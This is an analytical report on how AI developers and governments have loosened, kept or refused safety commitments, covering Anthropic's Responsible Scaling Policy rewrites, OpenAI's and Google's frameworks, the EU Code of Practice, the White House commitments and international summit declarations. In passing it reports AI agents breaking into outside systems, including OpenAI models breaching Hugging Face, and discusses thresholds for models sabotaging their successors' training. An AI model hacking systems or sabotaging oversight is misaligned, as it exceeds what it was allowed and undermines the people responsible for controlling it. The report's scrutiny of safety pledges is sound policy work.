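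Anthropic said the weapons risk comes from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for anyone who uses it, was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so it concluded that these employees made little difference to the risk. This argument is specific and may well be right, but one thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic also narrowed the standard just before first having to meet it. The company called the change minor and put it in a footnote.

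### What version 3.0 changed

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic began with a collective-action argument that the danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while the others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy, so the world could end up less safe than if that company had kept going. Anthropic therefore decided that it could not promise to meet the highest standards alone.

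This is the payoff of 0 for playing safe against a fast rival, and the public loses as well as the developer. Anthropic's argument assumes, without proof, that a pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down. It also assumes, again without proof, that a careful company can do much more good at the frontier than slightly behind it, even though a company that paused could still study its existing models. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it was preparing for "has not yet arisen".

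The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.0 listed both alongside four capability thresholds, as follows:

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
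| Help expert teams make new weapons with effects far worse than COVID-19 | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the likeliest routes to a weapon | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires RAND Security Level 4 |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on the models' abilities, the company's monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
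| Automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will. The gap between the columns is wider in the other two rows. RAND Security Level 4, which is meant to protect weights from theft by states, appears only in the right-hand column, though Williams and Freund point out that it was part of the company's earlier commitments. The insiders whom Anthropic excluded in 2025 reappear in the right-hand column, now including the chief executive, but only as a threat the industry should guard against once models can automate research.

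Anthropic changed the research threshold too. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document showing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was increasingly difficult, and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one year, and dropped the requirement to write an affirmative case.

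One can read this as a company removing a rule that was about to restrict it. That reading and Anthropic's complaint can both be true: the company said it had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so would trigger burdensome requirements.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains the new competitor clauses. It describes three scenarios, and Anthropic promises to delay its work in two of them.

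If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies when Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports the same policy for a leader, since the size of the lead determines how much caution the leader can take without being overtaken. But Anthropic does not define how large the lead has to be, and a leader that uses up its lead on safety will eventually be free of the promise.

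If every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay until it can. It needs strong evidence of those measures at every company that has such a model or will soon have one, which is hard to get when there are many competitors. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each of five rivals had strong measures, and its judgements were independent, it would be only 59% sure that all five did.

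In the remaining scenario, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay anything.

None of this requires Anthropic to delay in a close race where at least one serious rival is careless. The omission is deliberate, since this is the situation in the collective-action argument, but it is also where the old promise would have mattered most. The promises to delay also do not apply to less capable models, even ones that could help someone make a weapon. For those models, Anthropic relies on the protections in the middle column.

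Williams and Freund describe the result as a change of baseline. Under version 2, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same safeguards, but they differ when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because it then stays at the baseline, which is now weaker.

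In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more by publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals that it says are not "hard commitments". If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk that other companies' models already pose, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. A report needs outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

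### Whether candour makes up for the lost promise

Williams and Freund, writing for the British research organisation GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first. They thought Anthropic was more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, because breaking it would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning, and that a Risk Report that found the danger too high but justified a release would attract less attention. They worried that other companies would cite Anthropic as an excuse to loosen their own policies without adding transparency.

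They came to view the change more favourably after considering Anthropic's alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, but by its own reasoning it would then have fallen behind and lost influence. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also stress that the update left existing safeguards in place and weakened only what the company had promised to do later.

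I would not treat these three as the only options, and nor do Williams and Freund entirely.

They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or required board approval for every model above a certain capability. They add that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic had so far.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post that Williams and Freund discuss. He acknowledged that moving away from implied promises to pause was the biggest change in the policy. Part of his case was practical. He wrote that the ASL-3 protections had taken a great deal of effort to develop, and that the highest security standards, such as RAND Security Level 5, are not currently possible for anyone. He also thought that sufficient regulation did not look likely.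 His point about Level 5 is a good reason not to promise that level, but it does less to explain why Anthropic stopped promising Level 4.

Other critics object to breaking the promise, whatever the reason. Anthropic had never corrected the impression that the pledge was binding, and some dispute that it was ever as conditional as the company now suggests. Semafor quoted a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not change his mind when he heard the Sirens. A promise to pause is useful because it similarly keeps a company from changing its mind. If the company drops the promise when it becomes hard to keep, others have little reason to rely on its next one. In an assurance game, that lowers everyone's confidence that a careful rival will stay careful.

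The argument continued in the autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, one of which was that version 3.0 abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions, including delaying its Mythos model, supporting California's SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these had cost Anthropic a lot, but thought other considerations had forced several of them. The list is decent evidence that the company will give up money for safety, but it doesn't let rivals or regulators know what Anthropic will do next time, which was the purpose of the pledge.

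### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, it stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause even when Appendix A did not require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

The changes from May onwards are more mixed. In version 3.0, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team. Since version 3.3, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. This looks like a higher bar, although Anthropic says it tracks the real danger better. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, also narrowed the research threshold, which is not crossed if AI tools make research dramatically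 faster but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic now shares the fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, but it must disclose when it removes something from the public version.

Anthropic has kept its new procedural promises so far. It published a *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished one goal, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, so this is weaker evidence than an outside review would be.

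Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 bears more directly on its old promise. The company delayed its next training run, paused general releases, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported. It said it would extend the training delay if its safety and security work was not good enough by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company raised the standards it must meet before training and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

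*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing down enough to be safe. Amodei's company, Anthropic, then slowed down without waiting for its competitors. Its six-week delay was substantial, since leading American developers are often only a few months apart. The delay was much shorter than an open-ended pause, so it does not refute the collective-action argument, but it suggests that Anthropic could have promised something between an unlimited pause and no required pause.

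### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (as quoted in Fortune, 2025).

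OpenAI said that before using the clause, it would confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, a condition that The Decoder also reported, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than its rival's. A competitor must also have released the system, whereas Anthropic's 2024 clause only required a competitor to be on track to pass a threshold.

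These terms are stricter than Anthropic's were, but the condition about overall risk is less demanding than it sounds. Once a careless company has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little to the overall risk. Every other developer can reason the same way, so a single bad release could lead all of them to loosen their rules. OpenAI would decide whether the conditions were met.

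The framework was also vague about its highest level, Critical. According to a forum analysis from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not yet specified how it would respond to capabilities at that level. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI found that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's new safeguards to Astra and to a separate incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

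The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported OpenAI's announcement that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. The company was tightening its practices at the same time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*. It described its current safeguards again in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, but no finished replacement for the April 2025 framework is known from that period. The rewrite may therefore strengthen the framework, and whether it will keep the competitor clause is an open question.

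Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, used looser conditional language in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, on the grounds that they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. It said Google's own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether others adopted similar ones. This wording specifies no triggering event and does not require Google to announce that it has relied on the condition. Google therefore separated company plans from industry recommendations a year before Anthropic did, and attracted much less criticism for it. Google revised the framework again in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers.

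Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A dangerous model might therefore fall below that level because someone else's model could already do the same thing.

### Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's missing compute

Google published AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. The new principles instead promise human oversight, due diligence and consistency with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

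Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by citing global competition for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. That is a reason to work with democratic armed forces, but it doesn't show that the old pledge had failed to prevent the harm it targeted. Outsiders will also find it much harder to tell what would breach the new principles than what would have breached the old list.

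OpenAI reportedly failed to keep a promise of computing power for safety research, though it did not rewrite the promise. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled for computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

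The wording of OpenAI's pledge makes the shortfall hard to prove. The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, which soon became a small part of its total, and the company could have used it unevenly over the four years. OpenAI could also count safety work by other teams. It had never published a schedule or a running total, so outsiders could not check its progress, and the people best placed to complain had already left.

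The table lists the changes in date order, including OpenAI's unfulfilled promise, for which there is no new text.

| Company | Date | Old promise | New text or outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 to May 2024 | Dedicate 20% of the computing power secured by mid-2023 to controlling very advanced AI | No new text; the team reportedly received far less before OpenAI dissolved it | None known |
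| Anthropic | October 2024 | Loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards if a rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent ones | A need for flexibility in the policy as a whole; the clause is missing from the list of notable changes |
| Google | February 2025 | Do not pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Use human oversight and due diligence, in line with international law and human rights | Global competition, and the need for democracies to lead |
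| OpenAI | April 2025 | Meet fixed safety requirements before deployment | May adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions | A rival's release could change the overall risk |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Protect weights from all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for states | Excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Theft by a few employees adds little to the relevant risks |
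| Anthropic | February 2026 | Do not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Must delay highly capable models only if it has a clear lead or all relevant rivals are careful | Pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace |

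## Which companies never signed, or signed and did not deliver?

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice, the clearest case of a frontier developer rejecting a safety document that its main rivals accepted. Few companies refuse so openly, and more often they sign but then publish too little for anyone to tell whether they kept their commitments.

### Meta, xAI and the EU's Code

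The EU AI Act puts legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, in Europe. The Code of Practice turns these duties into steps a developer can follow. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of such models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signers less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved their compliance another way.

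The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and Meta rejected it eight days later. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that it introduced "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). Meta had already complained that the Commission's work in this area stifled innovation (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

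If the Code does ask for more than the Act, that is a fair reason to decline it, since a company doesn't have to promise more than the law requires. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to assess because the Commission offers the Code as a source of certainty. But Meta's worry has some merit, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signers follow the Code. The regulator could therefore judge a signer by a measure that the signer thinks has no basis in the Act.

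A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must report its measures to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body for these models) and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. A non-signer may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works.

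The gap analysis reduces what Meta gained by refusing to sign, since Meta may end up explaining to the regulator why it departs from a Code it never accepted. Signing would have bound it only loosely, because a signer can withdraw at any time and the AI Office said it would treat signers that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Meta still accepted the prospect of closer scrutiny rather than sign. It may have expected some of the measures to be costly, or wanted to oppose the Code publicly. Kaplan's reasons fit either explanation.

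Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. It said that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. For transparency and copyright, it has to show compliance by other means, as Meta does for all three areas. Calling xAI a holdout from the Code without saying which part would be misleading, because it accepted the chapter on the most serious risks.

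Neither position had changed by 9 September 2026, when the Commission's list had 21 full signers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Nvidia and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were also missing. A missing name is weaker evidence of refusal than an announcement like Kaplan's, because the Code has no deadline for signing and the Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear.

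The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which underlie the Code, took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

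The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta has had to answer more of them than the signers have. Having to answer more questions is the main disadvantage the Commission attached to not signing.

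### Late and missing frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check than most pledges because they set a February 2025 deadline for each signer's safety framework. The original sixteen signers came from Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, and four more joined in February 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments, and Google and Meta each published a version in February 2025. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks. Even if all twelve were Seoul signers, at least eight of the twenty signers had still not produced the main document they had promised. Mistral is the best-known company that METR has listed without a framework.

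Some of the lateness is excusable, because the four companies that joined last had much less time than the original sixteen. The count also depends on what METR found and accepted as a framework. But most of the signers had nine months' notice and could set their own thresholds, so the task was not very demanding.

A company can publish its framework on time even if the framework does little to restrict it. Under Meta's framework, for example, a dangerous model might not count as critical if a rival had released a similar one. Counting published frameworks shows which companies wrote one, but not whether it would ever stop a release.

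Samsung, Meta and three Chinese developers (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai) signed the Seoul commitments but are not listed as signers of the EU Code. A developer missing from the EU list may still have made safety promises elsewhere, including to its own government or industry.

### What sixteen companies could show for their White House promises

The most detailed study of delivery concerns an older pledge. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

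- test models by attacking them, using both staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits;
- research risks to society; and
- help to address major problems such as climate change and cancer.

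In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text of the commitments. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, awarding a point if the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest in discussion. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

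The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The paper gives an average of 17% for this commitment in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but the lower figure matches its detailed scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Google and Amazon scored above zero but below those three, so they must have met one each. The total is 8 points out of a possible 48, or 16.7%.

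A zero means the researchers found no adequate evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some signers barely develop their own models, so they had little to protect.

Companies scored an average of 34% on rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, and eight scored zero. A company's silence is stronger evidence of inaction here than for some other commitments, because a reward can only attract reports if people know about it, which gives a company good reason to publicize one. Wang and colleagues were surprised by the low scores for the same reason.

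Other scores are probably too generous. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models. Among the eight that made such models, the average was 84%. The researchers also gave credit for steps in the right direction even if a company's other actions undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

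All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. This suggests that companies deliver most reliably on promises that match their commercial interests, though a study of public documents will find more of what companies like to publicise.

The study can't show whether signing changed what companies did. The seven original signers scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the early signers scored higher largely because of things they would have done anyway. The White House never asked for a record of each company's practices before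 it signed, which would be needed to find out. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did to meet a commitment, perhaps six months after making it.

The wording of the 2023 commitments makes breaches even harder to prove. The version companies signed in July covered only models more powerful overall than the best released at the time, including GPT-4. A company behind the leaders could therefore release a new model that the commitments did not cover. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signer's own best.

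METR's count of frameworks and Wang and colleagues' scores are both limited to what companies disclose, so a company with excellent safeguards will do badly if it publishes little, and one that describes its safeguards well will do better than it deserves. OpenAI's reported failure to give safety research the promised computing power fell within the period studied, but it did not count because the evidence came from the press. OpenAI did lose a point for failing to show that it empowered its trust and safety teams.

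The scores are also nearly two years old and predate Meta's February 2025 framework. They are better evidence of how companies treated their first major promises to a government than of what those companies do now.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. The text that the six companies signed is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of it. The first of its four undertakings requires each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems. An internal team and an external auditor check these controls and report to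 a board committee.

The Accord has no penalties and no federal agency to check compliance. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. None of the four undertakings requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. They also don't cover the theft of model weights, the subject on which companies had shown the least under the 2023 commitments. When journalists asked how the administration would monitor the companies, the White House did not answer directly.

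At their meeting with officials in December, the signers committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. This makes the first undertaking easier to check, provided the companies publish the standards.

Much of the Accord repeats what the companies were already doing or would soon have to do. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already have internal safety teams and that some executives had been voicing the same concerns for weeks. California had also just created a process for validating AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act before Congress covers risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. Signing added little work for a company preparing for these laws. The external audit is probably the most useful part, because people outside the company also judge whether its controls work.

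The Accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. People can therefore cite the signatures to argue either for a law based on the Accord or that no law is needed.

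Critics quoted by the Los Angeles Times doubted that self-policing would be enough. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called the Accord "no substitute for hard law" and pointed out that new generations of models are now released within weeks of each other. An annual audit would miss several. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that internal teams and hired evaluators are vulnerable to pressure from the company that pays them.

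Sarah Myers West of the research group AI Now said that the Accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that the Biden-era commitments included. She is right, and this counts against the Accord, since even the more specific text was too vague for Wang and colleagues to score without frequent disagreement. She also said that self-regulation had consistently failed. That goes further than Wang and colleagues' evidence, which shows large differences between companies and can't distinguish promises they broke from promises they kept without publishing proof.

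### What a signature shows when the text costs little

A signature is evidence that a company is careful only if a less careful company would have been less likely to sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers intend to be careful, and that 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones would sign a particular text. Learning that a developer has signed then raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 51%. A signature is therefore weak evidence when almost every developer signs. A refusal would be stronger evidence, because it would lower the chance to 33%. If the text were demanding enough that 80% of the careful developers and 20% of the careless ones would sign, a signature would raise the chance to 80%.

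The table covers the Accord's six signers and three other large developers, and compares the Accord with two earlier texts. The percentages are Wang and colleagues' scores.

| Company | 2023 White House commitments | EU Code, September 2026 | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed; 83% | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed; 80% | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed; 77% | Signed | Signed |
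| Microsoft | Signed; 73% | Signed | Not a signer |
| Amazon | Signed; 67% | Signed | Not a signer |
| Meta | Signed; 67% | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Signed; 50% | Not on the list | Signed |
| xAI | Not a signer | Safety and security chapter only | Signed |
| Mistral | Not a signer | Signed | Not a signer |

Only three of the Accord's six signers have signed the whole EU Code. Meta signed the Accord, which has no regulator behind it, and refused the EU Code, which a regulator would use to judge it, as one would expect if companies sign when they have little to lose. There are other possible explanations. The EU Code also deals with copyright, which the Accord does not cover, and an American company may find it harder to refuse its own president than the European Commission. Neither Meta nor Google, which signed both texts, had signed President Macron's Paris Call at its launch in November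 2026, so a company's record on one pledge is a poor guide to what it will do about the next.

The companies missing from the Accord may not have refused to sign it. Microsoft and Amazon had signed both earlier texts, and the White House may not have invited them to sign this one.

Signing the Accord also carried some legal risk. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

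In an assurance game, an easy pledge can still be useful if it makes each company more confident that its rivals are being careful. But the companies would need to see one another's audit results, and under the Accord each company's auditor reports to a committee of its own board. If the signers published even a summary of each audit, their rivals could rely on more than the signature.

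## Which states have refused or left international AI agreements?

In November 2023 the United States, China and the United Kingdom all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the first global AI summit. MeriTalk, a news site covering US government technology, counts 28 signatories and describes the declaration as heavily focused on safety. The three governments have seldom signed the same text since. At least one of them did not join each of the later agreements: the Paris statement of 2025, two agreements on military AI and the Paris Call of 2026.

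All of these cases are refusals to join. No government has publicly renounced an AI declaration it had signed. The closest thing to an exit is the United States' withdrawal from several international bodies that do some work on AI.

### Why Washington and London declined the Paris statement

France and India co-hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and asked governments to sign a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence. Dozens of countries signed, including China. The United States and Britain did not sign (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

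The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which Canada's Prime Minister's Office published in 2025, was mostly about economic development. Its six priorities include wider access to AI, competitive markets, better jobs and environmental sustainability. It lists safety as one of seven qualities that AI should have, alongside openness and transparency. The practical results were a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory to study AI's energy use and a network of observatories to study its effect on work. A government could therefore decline the statement without refusing to test or restrict anything.

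The United States gave no immediate reason for not signing the summit statement, according to CNA's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, but Vice President JD Vance had set out its views in a speech there. He said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and that American AI must stay free of ideological bias and never become a tool for censorship. His examples were two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR privacy rules, which he thought cost smaller companies too much. He also warned against buying cheap technology from authoritarian governments, without naming China. The statement would not have extended either European law to American companies, so Vance seems to have been objecting to the direction of policy more than to the text itself.

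A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The government also thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided some "harder questions" on national security. Its complaint that the text did too little about some of the most serious threats was nearly the opposite of Vance's worry about too much control.

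China had less to object to because the statement favoured open AI models and help for developing countries. A month earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had made a strong reasoning model freely available.

### How the United States came to sign in New Delhi

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He argued for cooperation between independent nations instead. The United States still supported some international projects involving AI. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to help verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons. In July 2025, China had proposed the kind of institution that Kratsios opposed, a World AI Cooperation Organisation that might be based in Shanghai.

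In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations. None of them exists mainly to govern AI, but some do work on it. They include the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends human rights on the internet and has issued joint statements on AI, and the United Nations University, which studies AI policy. The OECD, whose AI principles the United States accepted in 2019, was not on the list. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of December 2026. UNESCO's members adopted a detailed recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, when the United States was not a member. The United States objected to UNESCO's social and cultural programmes and its admission of Palestine, not to its work on AI.

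Kratsios, who led the American delegation to the fourth summit in New Delhi, said there on 20 February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." According to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), he argued that bureaucracy and central control would hold back the use of AI, and that a focus on speculative risks would protect established companies from competition and isolate developing countries. He also said that controls adopted in the name of safety could end up serving tyrants, and complained that UN forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

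Some of this is a reasonable worry about any regulation, since large companies can afford lawyers that small ones can't, and a body with the power to control AI could abuse it. The United States also had a commercial interest. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the rejection of global governance alongside a programme to export American AI technology, with new financing for foreign buyers. Kratsios told other countries that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology", which in practice would often be American.

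A day after his speech, the United States endorsed the summit's declaration. Early reports that it and China had stayed out were wrong. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that delegates had expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday with the support of 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China. MeriTalk lists the European Union, Britain, Iran and Russia among the other supporters.

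Endorsing the declaration was consistent with what Kratsios had said, because the text is non-binding and gives no international body control over AI. Its signers stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. Only one of their seven areas of action concerns secure and trusted AI, while others include science, skills and access to AI resources. Kratsios welcomed the change in the summit's name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact". The summits' move towards the American position probably explains the signature better than a change in American policy does.

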